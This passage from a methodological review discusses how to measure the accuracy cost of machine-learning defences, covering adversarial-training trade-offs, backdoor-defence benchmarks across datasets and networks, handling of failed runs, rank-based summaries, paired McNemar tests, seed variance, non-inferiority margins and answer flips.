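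The answer also depends on the definition of robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes a stable prediction from a correct one. If a model is wrong more than half the time, making its predictions more stable can lower its robust accuracy.

Recent results show that at least some of the loss is avoidable. Wang, Ding and Wang still call the trade-off persistent, but they reduced it in pretrained networks by updating only the roughly 5% of parameters that adversarial training changes most. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's clean accuracy by 3.04 points and its robust accuracy by 2.83 points compared with LoRA, a common method that trains small added components instead. The batch-normalisation setting and the generated training images also raised clean accuracy without a comparable loss of protection.

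Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and no undefended model can exceed 100%, so at most 6.32 points of accuracy loss can be unavoidable at that model's level of robustness. The theorem applies only to the constructed task, so it gives no minimum loss for photographs. A measured accuracy loss therefore describes a defence together with a training recipe.

### A protocol for equal tuning

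Testers can report both default and tuned results by treating the default as a search with one trial. They would run every method once at its published settings, then tune each with the same search budget, fixed in advance. The undefended baseline should get the same budget. In backdoor removal, every method should also get the same amount of clean data.

The tuning budget can be a number of trials or an amount of computing time. Bao and Bindschaedler report that one pass of DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as one pass of ordinary training, so DP-SGD would get far fewer trials if both had equal computing time. Equal trials are better for learning what each method can achieve, while equal time is better for advising someone with a fixed budget. In private training, the chosen settings depend on the records, so the search can itself reveal something about those records, and a formal privacy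 guarantee has to include that leakage.

Testers should choose settings on a validation set, which is labelled data kept apart from the training and test sets, and use the test set only for the final result. Rice and colleagues describe this as the proper way to stop training early, although their headline comparison used the test set. Aerni and colleagues also applied their 88% requirement to test accuracy. Using the test set this way probably made little difference to their conclusion, because the gaps in leakage were large, but it could change which of two methods ranks higher when they are half a point apart.

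The report should state the rule for selecting a model, because a model chosen for clean accuracy will differ from one chosen for robustness. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which limits how unequally a robust model may treat different groups, uses a different rule for each type of model. The undefended model has the lowest validation error on clean data, the ordinary robust model has the lowest validation error under attack, and the fair model has the lowest error under attack among those that meet the fairness limit. The experimenters fixed that limit before looking at the test set. A limit on accuracy cost could work the same way.

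Finally, testers should publish the whole trade-off curve, with the undefended model as its first point. Hou and Liu's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show why. The rows vary only in how far the altered training images could differ from the originals.

| Largest pixel change in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost (points) | Robust accuracy, 4-step limit | Robust accuracy, 8-step limit |
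|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 95.09% | 0 | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | 2.00 | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 3.98 | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 6.58 | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 11.02 | 65.71% | 43.10% |

A paper that reported only the last row would give an accuracy loss of 11.02 points. Someone who expects attackers to stay within 4 steps could get almost the same protection while losing 6.58 points, or most of it while losing 2 points.

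## Does a cost measured on one dataset or architecture hold on another?

Hou and Liu's trade-off curve describes one network on one dataset of small images, and it may not predict the accuracy loss for a different network or larger images. The most detailed evidence on this comes from backdoor defences, some of which leave a model usable on one dataset but unusable on another.

Abad and colleagues tested defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with four networks. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The attacker poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images. The attacks were BadNets (a patch), Blended, WaNet (which bends the image slightly), AdvDoor (which adds a computed pattern) and Narcissus (which leaves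 the labels of its poisoned images correct). AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on ImageNet even without a defence, so the ImageNet results cover only the other three.

The table gives averages over networks and attacks when 5% of the training images were poisoned.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
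| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| TR | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | no result | no result |

NAD and PDB also did well on MNIST, with clean accuracy of about 92% to 99%. Researchers who stopped testing at CIFAR-100 would recommend these two defences and reject Metasift. On ImageNet, however, Metasift was the only defence tested that both stopped the attacks and left a usable model.

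The accuracy costs are just as far apart. When trained on clean data without a defence, the four networks average 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet. With the same clean data, NAD lowers the average by 11.6 points on CIFAR-100 and about 69 on ImageNet. Metasift lowers it by 67.3 points on CIFAR-100 but raises it by about 1.5 on ImageNet. This small gain is probably due to an error in the baseline. The undefended ResNet-18 scores 57.7% on ImageNet when trained on clean data but 64% to 65% when trained on poisoned data, so the clean run looks faulty. If its score is replaced with 64%, Metasift's accuracy cost on ImageNet is about zero.

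Measuring a defence's accuracy loss without an attack can also mislead. ABL, the defence based on unlearning, keeps 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when no data is poisoned, so it appears not to reduce accuracy. Its clean accuracy falls to 53.1% when 5% of the data is poisoned and to 17.9% when 20% is. On ImageNet, it falls from 69.7% without poisoning to 0.2% at the lowest poisoning rate.

A defence's results also depend on the network. TR is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the developer can replace. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-121, it left attack success at about 7% and clean accuracy at about 63%. With the vision transformer, clean accuracy stayed relatively high, but about half of the attacks still worked. The effect of changing the network depends on the dataset. For many defences, the transformer gave the worst results on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet with Metasift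 it gave the best.

### Runs that failed

PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering have no ImageNet results because they did not finish within ten hours. Some other runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. If an average skips these runs, a defence benefits from failing on the hardest dataset. Without poison, PDB keeps 71.6% on CIFAR-100, which is also its average over CIFAR-100 and ImageNet if the missing result is skipped. NAD keeps 68.3% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet, for an average of 34.2%. PDB's average is about twice NAD's, although the two differ by only 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, the only one of these datasets where both produced a model.

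Missing runs may also explain why a defence sometimes scores higher than no defence. BadExpert averages 82.4% on CIFAR-100 without poison, 2.5 points above the average for the undefended networks. If its VGG-19 runs were missing, it should be compared with the other three undefended networks, which also average 82.4%. On ImageNet, BadExpert is more than nine points above the undefended average, and omitting any one network would explain only part of that gap.

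Some of the attack results on ImageNet suggest the same problem. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives every image the same label has a clean accuracy of 0.1%. Its attack success is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average attack success at the lowest poisoning rate is 42.9%, or three sevenths. Reback, another defence that collapsed, averages 57.1%, or four sevenths, at each of the three higher rates. These averages are probably just the share of broken models that always predict the attacker's class. They also suggest that only seven of the twelve runs expected from three attacks and four networks finished in each case.

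There are several ways to deal with the gaps, and each changes the result:

- **Fill in a constant classifier's score.** *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of tools that build models automatically, does this because failures "do not occur at random". It gives PDB an average of 35.9%, close to NAD's.
- **Keep only the datasets where every method finished.** Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. They repeated their analysis this way and the main findings held. Here it would remove ImageNet, the dataset that separates the defences most.
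- **Average over every possible rank.** Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, consider all the complete rankings that fit the known results. If A beat B and C is missing, C may come first, second or third, with equal weight. That is reasonable when nobody could afford to run C, but too generous when C ran and crashed.
- **Use what a real user would fall back on.** Wünsch, Noltenius and colleagues (2025) recommend this in a study of how comparisons handle failed methods.

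The last option suits defences best, but the tester has to fill in both accuracy and attack success. A developer whose defence never finishes might deploy the model undefended. The accuracy cost is then zero, and attack success stays at its undefended level, about 80% for BadNets on ImageNet. If the tester filled in only the accuracy, a defence that crashes would seem to protect the model without reducing its accuracy. A developer might also switch to another defence, and the average would then partly describe that defence. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) lists this as a drawback of replacing missing values in general.

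Many benchmark studies don't report how they treated missing results, according to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021). Whatever rule a tester picks, the table should include the failed cells, the reason for each failure, and the time and memory limits, so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Why the cost changes

Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet changes the number of classes, the image size and the amount of data all at once. Abad and colleagues' results therefore show that the accuracy loss changes, but mostly don't show why. Several explanations are plausible, though some have better support than others.

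A cost measured on one dataset may not hold on another, partly because an easy dataset can hide the damage a defence does. Every undefended network gets at least 98% of MNIST digits right. This suggests that the digits are so easy to tell apart that a network could probably lose much of what it has learned and still classify them.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 comes closer to testing the effect of the number of classes, because the two datasets have the same image size and number of training images. In VanillaBench's comparisons between exactly matching architectures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100, though the networks differ between the two datasets. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more classes from that of fewer images per class. Metasift does badly on CIFAR-100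 but well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the number of classes can't be the full explanation. Perhaps the clean subset of training data that Metasift searches for is too small on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class while ImageNet averages over 1,000, but this is a guess.

A defence's cost can differ between datasets even when they have the same number of classes and the same image size. Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors in finished models, on the public models in their SECURITYNET collection. If these models were clean, it wrongly flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Both datasets have ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the difference must come from the contents of the images or from the particular models.

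Some defences fail on larger datasets because they take too long to run. Abad and colleagues attribute these timeouts to methods that scale badly because they repeatedly cluster the network's internal features or run long optimisations. They measured running times but did not vary dataset size on its own.

The evidence for an effect of the network is stronger, since TR's results on DenseNet-121 and the transformer come from the same dataset and attacks. Abad and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning for convolutional networks. That is plausible but untested, and the transformer differs in other ways too. For example, its undefended accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 91.1%, compared with 72.4% to 79.1% for the other three networks. Capacity alone doesn't predict the accuracy loss well. In Hou and Liu's experiments, the larger network lost less accuracy than the smaller one on CIFAR-10 but more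 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Finally, the defence's settings may not suit the new dataset. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses 0.5 for one setting of its repair step on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, a twentyfold range. Unsuitable defaults could therefore explain NAD's collapse in accuracy on ImageNet. This explanation is the easiest to check, by tuning NAD on ImageNet and seeing whether its accuracy recovers.

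### Combining losses from several datasets

Suppose an uneven defence lowers accuracy by 0.1, 2 and 15 points on three datasets, and a steady one lowers it by 5, 6 and 6. Their mean losses are nearly equal, but almost everyone should prefer one to the other. A company whose inputs are 80% like the first dataset, 15% like the second and 5% like the third would lose 1.1 points with the uneven defence and 5.2 with the steady one. A company that doesn't know its mix of inputs may prefer the steady defence, which loses at most 6 points on any of the three datasets.

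The table compares several summaries. For the added errors, it assumes undefended accuracies of 99%, 80% and 70%.

| Summary | Uneven | Steady | Favours | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 5.70 | 5.67 | Neither | The spread |
| Median loss | 2 | 6 | Uneven | The 15-point loss |
| Worst loss | 15 | 6 | Steady | The two datasets where the uneven defence is cheaper |
| Mean added errors | 23% | 183% | Uneven | That one easy dataset decides the result |
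| Mean rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | Uneven | The size of every difference |

The steady defence's 183% comes almost entirely from the first dataset, where losing 5 points of accuracy raises the error rate from 1% to 6%. That matters a great deal, but only to someone who works with such data.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects to averaging more generally, because a point of accuracy on one task may not be comparable to a point on another, and one extreme result can outweigh all the rest. He makes an exception for closely related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different hospitals. Otherwise he recommends tests based on ranks. The simplest test for two methods is the sign test, which counts wins, and here the uneven defence wins by two datasets to one. The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which Demšar prefers, also ranks the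 differences by size, from smallest to largest. The uneven defence leads by 4 points (rank 1) and 4.9 points (rank 2), and the steady one leads by 9 points (rank 3). Each defence's ranks add up to 3, so the result is a tie.

Three datasets are too few for either test. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win on all three datasets 25% of the time by chance. Demšar's table for the sign test starts at five datasets, where one method has to win on all five. Even that happens by chance 6.25% of the time, so six wins out of six (3.1%) are safer. The sample size is the number of independent datasets, and adding test images or networks on the same dataset doesn't increase it. Most papers on backdoor defences use three datasets, so they can't support a general claim of this kind.

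When a study compares more than two methods by mean rank, whether two of them differ significantly can also depend on which others are included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, construct two methods that each beat the other by 30 points on ten of 20 datasets, so they are equal when compared directly. Adding three other methods makes their mean ranks differ by 1.5, more than the 1.4 needed for significance. A researcher could benefit from this, even unintentionally, by including several weak variants of a new method. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

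Ranks also conceal disasters. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, give an example in which one method gets 81% against a rival's 80% on 30 datasets, and 10% against 95% on another ten. It wins three quarters of the time, and a mean rank rewards it for that. Their remedy multiplies each rank by

(best score − worst score) / (own score − worst score),

so that a method well behind the best gets a larger, and therefore worse, value. But this weight again depends on the other methods. If the best defence keeps 70% accuracy and another keeps 60%, the second has a weight of 2 when the worst in the pool keeps 50%. When the worst has collapsed to 0%, the weight is only 1.17. Collapsed models are common among backdoor defences, and including one would make the survivors look more alike.

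*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) points out that Demšar's tests also handle only one measure of quality at a time. A ranking by clean accuracy alone would put BadExpert first on both datasets in the first table, although most of the attacks still work against it.

Summaries are more useful for groups of similar datasets than for a whole benchmark. In Dening and colleagues' comparison, a neural method called DeepHit ranks near the bottom on small datasets and first on those with at least 5,000 records, so its overall rank depends mainly on how many datasets of each size the benchmark contains. A tester with only three datasets has too few to group and should report all three accuracy losses. If a shorter summary is needed, giving the mean together with the worst loss leaves out the least information.

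### Choosing which combinations to run

Few teams can test every dataset with every network, and results from only some of the combinations can be impossible to interpret. The main experiments in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) use a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on GTSRB, so either the data or the network could explain a difference in cost. The paper adds other datasets and networks in an appendix. *Lite-BD* (2026) tests a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and three more networks on CIFAR-10. This separates the effect of the data from the effect of the network, but it doesn't show whether a network that does well on CIFAR-10 also does well on harder data.

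Testing whether an accuracy loss holds across both datasets and architectures takes at least four combinations, two datasets with two networks each. Suppose a defence lowers a convolutional network's accuracy by 2 points on small images and 5 on large ones, and a transformer's by 4 on small images. If the effects of dataset and architecture add up, the transformer should lose 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points on large images. If it loses 20, the other 13 come from combining the transformer with large images, and tests that changed only one factor at a time would have missed them.

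Abad and colleagues advise prioritising variety in datasets and architectures over the number tested. Adding a transformer and a dataset with many classes and large images is much more likely to expose a problem than adding a second convolutional network and a second set of small images. A reasonable minimum is therefore CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with a ResNet and a vision transformer. Each combination needs an undefended baseline, a run with the defence but no attack, and a run with both. If more experiments are possible, the first addition should be a third kind of data, preferably close to what the intended users have.

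A team with one new defence could test the four combinations with and without an attack, three times each, in 24 runs. The usual objection is computing time. Abad and colleagues' completed runs took more than 170 days of computing, and the whole project used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. But those 170 days covered about 2,800 runs, at roughly an hour and a half each. At the same average, 24 runs would take about 35 hours, plus the time to train the undefended models. The ImageNet runs would take longer than average, so the true figure is higher, but still far below 170 days.

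Most of the remaining work is rerunning older defences for comparison. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would report, so that each team only has to run its own method. Someone would have to maintain the list, and researchers would have to be willing to use it. Any mistake in it would also spread to every paper that relied on it, as probably happened on a small scale when a CIFAR-10 score ended up among VanillaBench's CIFAR-100 baselines. Storing the trained models and the failed runs alongside the scores would let other teams check a suspicious number.

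## When is a small accuracy drop real, and when is there no loss?

NAD lowers a model's accuracy on ImageNet so much that no statistical test is needed, but most disputed losses are far smaller. MixedNUTS would dominate one model on the RobustBench list, except that this model classifies four more images out of 10,000 correctly. Even if those were the only four images on which the two models differed, the same model would get all four right by chance one time in eight.

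Chance affects a measured accuracy drop in two ways. The test set is a finite sample, so another 10,000 images would give slightly different scores. The starting weights and the order of the data also vary between training runs, so retraining the same model changes its score.

### Comparing the two models image by image

If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *N* images varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At 95% accuracy and 10,000 images, this is 0.22 percentage points.

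Suppose an undefended model gets 95.0% of 10,000 images right and the defended model gets 94.6%. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add, and the 95% interval for the loss would be 0.4 ± 0.6 points, or −0.2 to 1.0, so the loss could easily be zero.

But the scores aren't independent, since the tester used the same images for both models. An unusually easy test set raises both scores and hardly affects the difference. What matters is how often exactly one of the models is right. Let *b* be the number of images that the defended model newly gets wrong and *c* the number that it newly gets right. The loss and its standard error, as fractions, are

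loss = (*b* − *c*)/*N*,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*.

Suppose *b* = 120 and *c* = 80. The loss is still 0.4 points, but the standard error is only 0.14 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.68 points, which excludes zero.

McNemar's test (1947) uses the same two counts. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 40²/200 = 8, and a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. The 9,800 images on which the models agree do not affect the statistic.

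The same loss of 0.4 points can therefore be clear or doubtful, depending on how many disagreements lie behind it.

| Newly wrong | Newly right | 95% interval for the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| 120 | 80 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| 230 | 190 | −0.002 to 0.80 |
| 513 | 473 | −0.22 to 1.02 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' errors were independent, and it gives the same interval as the independent calculation. A reader can't tell from the two accuracies alone which row applies, so a paper should also report *b* and *c*.

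Most recent work on this problem concerns language models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. As with a defence, the question is whether changing the model made it worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided McNemar's test with exact coin-toss probabilities. On 25,282 benchmark questions, storing some of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's intermediate values at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points. If the change had no real effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. They also calculate that treating the two models' scores as independent makes the standard error 2.2 times too large for a typical compressed model, which has about 50% accuracy and disagrees with the original on about 10% of questions.

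They also report detecting a drop of 0.29 points in a larger Llama model, though the evidence for it is weaker. They combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. For this model, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Because any one of the three tests can flag a model, the false alarm rate could in principle reach 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

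Pairing helps most when the models are similar, as a defended model and its own baseline usually are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of different language models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. A language model can also answer the same question differently on each attempt, which adds noise that image classifiers mostly lack. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

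### Training the models again

A paired test on two finished models shows whether those two models differ in accuracy. To learn the defence's general effect, a researcher also needs to know how much the result would change with another training run.

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 training runs of one CIFAR-10 network that differed only in the random seed. Accuracies around 90.5% and 91.0% were about equally common. One defended run and one undefended run could therefore differ by half a point even if the defence had no effect.

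Giving both models the same seed probably doesn't remove the random variation between their training runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between two runs as changing the seed, depending on how long training lasts. A defence that alters the training images or the gradients changes far more than one bit.

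Jordan also trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half. Those runs had scored higher mostly because they happened to suit particular test images, rather than because they were better networks. He estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, or a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

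Jordan's figures imply that two undefended networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds disagree on about 420 of the 10,000 test images. These disagreements go into *b* and *c* and widen the interval, so a paired test on a single pair of runs already allows for variation between seeds. The third row of the table above has 420 disagreements, and a loss of 0.4 points is no longer clear there. The 200 disagreements in the second row would be more typical of a defence that adjusts a finished model than of one that retrains it from scratch.

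The paired interval does not account for real differences in quality between runs. Jordan found that these differences were small in his standard setting but large when training was short, when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test data differed in kind from the training data. He didn't examine adversarial or private training, so his results don't show that they are equally stable.

Fine-tuned language models can be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve its accuracy with new training data. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. A paired test would very likely have shown, correctly, that the second model differed significantly from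 the other two, even though all three were trained with the same recipe.

From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that detecting a true difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. These estimates are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, one of which collapsed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) similarly reports for image generators that retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same generator.

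Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied how often such noise leads researchers to the wrong conclusion. On five tasks involving images, text and proteins, they varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for most sources. The choice of training and test data caused the most variance. Starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and the search for good settings caused about as much as the starting weights.

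They then simulated comparisons in which a researcher runs each method once and declares a winner if the gap is as large as a typical published improvement. About 10% of these comparisons found a difference that wasn't there, and about 75% missed a meaningful one. They propose instead running both methods many times and declaring a winner only if one beats the other in at least 75% of the pairs. This kept false detections to about 5% and reduced missed differences to about 30%.

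They also found that repeating runs with new starting weights alone is a poor use of computing time. If *k* runs share the same data split and settings, their scores are correlated. With variance σ² for one run and correlation ρ between runs, the variance of their average is

σ²/*k* + ρσ²(*k* − 1)/*k*.

More runs shrink only the first term. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs is no better than two independent ones. In their experiments, varying only the starting weights did no better than two independent runs, while varying everything except the search for settings did much better on most tasks. That approach took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for every run.

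The simplest way to measure a defence's accuracy loss is to train several pairs of defended and undefended models, calculate the loss for each pair, and put an interval around the average. With few pairs, the interval's multiplier is larger than 1.96 because the standard deviation is uncertain. If the loss varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, roughly what Jordan's results suggest, the intervals are as follows.

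| Pairs of runs | Multiplier | 95% interval around the average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.14 |

Five pairs are enough to establish a loss of 0.4 points, but three, a common number in papers, are too few. However, every pair uses the same test images, so this interval covers only the randomness of training. Wang makes the same objection to judging language models by the spread of repeated runs on one benchmark. An interval that also covers the choice of test examples has to be computed by resampling the runs and the examples together, as *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) does for some of its comparisons, with five training seeds.

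### Showing that a loss is small enough

When a paper reports that a defence caused "no significant loss" of accuracy, as many do, the test may have been too small to detect one. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares two versions of an image-recognition system over three seeds. The average difference is 0.033 points, with a 95% interval from −1.786 to 1.719. The paper correctly states that this doesn't establish equal performance. A defence with the same result could be lowering accuracy by more than a point and a half.

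An experiment cannot show that a loss is exactly zero, but it can show that the loss is smaller than some amount. Non-inferiority tests, which come from clinical trials, are designed for this. The tester first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is worse by more than the margin, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains. The defence passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, so a small or noisy test makes passing harder rather than easier.

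The tester compares the upper end of the interval for the loss with the margin. In the worked example the upper end is 0.68 points, so the defence passes with a margin of 1 point. It fails with a margin of 0.5 points, even though the measured loss is only 0.4, because the true loss could well be 0.6. The defence can pass at 1 point even when McNemar's test shows that it reduces accuracy, because a loss can be real and still be smaller than 1 point.

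The margin has to come before the results. A tester who has already seen the 0.68 could choose a margin of 0.7 and pass. Recent papers set it in quite different ways:

- *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points, on the grounds that 2,000 test items can't resolve anything finer, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes are expensive. (If two models rarely disagree, a paired comparison on 2,000 items can in fact resolve less than a point.)
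- *Self-Verifier Capture* uses half the improvement that an established method achieves, or twice the standard error of the original model's score if that is larger.
- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses 0.005 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, partly because smaller differences would have no practical meaning.

Basing the margin on measurement noise gives noisier experiments a more lenient standard. For a security defence, it makes more sense to start from the harm that attacks do. The limit described earlier, the largest loss that even a perfect defence could justify, depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. The margin should be below that limit, because no real defence stops every attack.

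Small benchmarks can rarely support a useful margin. This matters for defences against prompt injection because Jia and colleagues found that some of them substantially reduce a language model's general abilities. Suppose a model's score on 200 questions falls from 45% to 35% when a defence is added. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval for the loss is 10 ± 9.5 points, so the loss could be half a point or nearly 20. Comparing the answers question by question would narrow the interval. If 25 answers became wrong and 5 became right, the paired interval would be about 5 to 15 points.

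Suppose the score doesn't change, because 10 answers become wrong and 10 become right. The paired interval is still ± 4.4 points, so the test can't rule out a loss of 4 points. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, a tester needs about 10,500 questions for a 90% chance of showing that a harmless defence loses less than 1 point, or about 2,600 to show that it loses less than 2 points.

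Testers can run a large benchmark faster by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran their original model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness, and 5,604 questions never changed between right and wrong. Removing these nearly halved the work and kept most of the disagreements that later appeared in compressed models. To calculate the accuracy loss, the tester still needs to divide by the original number of questions.

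### Answers that change while the average stays the same

In the example with 10 answers lost and 10 gained, accuracy is unchanged even though one answer in ten has switched between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these switches flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found many flips in compressed language models whose accuracy had barely changed, and those models were also noticeably worse at writing free-form answers.

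*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that 145 of 1,707 published results for compressed models show exactly the same accuracy as the original model. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. McNemar's test correctly gives a p-value of 1 for that case, since nothing suggests that either model is more accurate. Equal counts are fairly easy to get by chance on such a short test, but a user would still find that about one answer in three had changed.

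Image-security researchers have counted these changes since at least 2019. DEEPSEC, a platform for testing attacks and defences, reports the share of test images that a defence corrects and the share that it sacrifices. The change in accuracy is the first share minus the second. In the worked example, the defence corrects 0.8% of images and sacrifices 1.2%. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) argues that the platform's results are fundamentally flawed, partly because the platform tests each defence with attacks built against undefended models. That is a good reason to distrust its security rankings, but the two counts are still worth adopting because a weak attack doesn't affect how many ordinary images a model gets right.

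*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term negative flip rate for the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It treats these errors as a drawback of any software update, because users notice when something that used to work stops working. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports the same problem in security updates, where a new model can be more accurate and more robust overall but still fail on ordinary images or attacks that the old model handled correctly. The paper adds a constraint to adversarial training so that the new model still resists the attacks that the old one resisted.

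Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues suggest that changes in 5% or more of the answers can be significant. Kübler and colleagues object that flips happen even when the model is unchanged. Rerunning the same Llama model, or moving it to different hardware, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers, because tiny rounding errors accumulate. One compressed version had 8.7% flips and no measurable loss of accuracy, while another had 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, so the flip rate alone was not enough to tell which had lost accuracy.

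Flips are a poor test of whether a model has become less accurate, but a user who depends on particular answers has reason to care about them. A defence's flips should be compared with those that occur without it. On CIFAR-10, two undefended networks trained from different seeds would disagree on about 4% of images, so a retrained defence with 4% flips is no more disruptive than ordinary retraining. A defence that only adjusts a finished model should be compared with rerunning that model, which should change almost nothing for an image classifier.

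### Losses concentrated in one class or group

Flips do more damage if they are concentrated in one class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Suppose cats account for 60 of the 120 newly wrong images in the worked example and 20 of the 80 newly right ones. The defence then loses 4 points on cats and has no net loss across the other nine classes, although the overall loss is only 0.4 points.

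The paired formula also works for a single class, and gives an interval of 2.3 to 5.7 points for the loss on cats. But a tester who checks ten classes and reports the worst has ten chances to find an apparent loss by luck. Dividing the 5% error rate by ten allows for this and widens the interval to 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the loss on cats would still be clear. Kübler and colleagues use simulation to make the same allowance when they test whether the worst drop among several benchmarks is larger than chance would produce. Their test of the pooled results is better at finding a small loss spread evenly across the benchmarks.

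The best-known evidence of unequal losses comes from private training. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports that DP-SGD lowers accuracy most for groups with few training examples or more complex data, and that classes that already had low accuracy tend to lose more. The proposed explanation is that a model fits rare examples poorly, so they produce large gradients. Clipping cuts large gradients the most, which slows learning on those examples, and the added noise then obscures more of the little signal they contribute.

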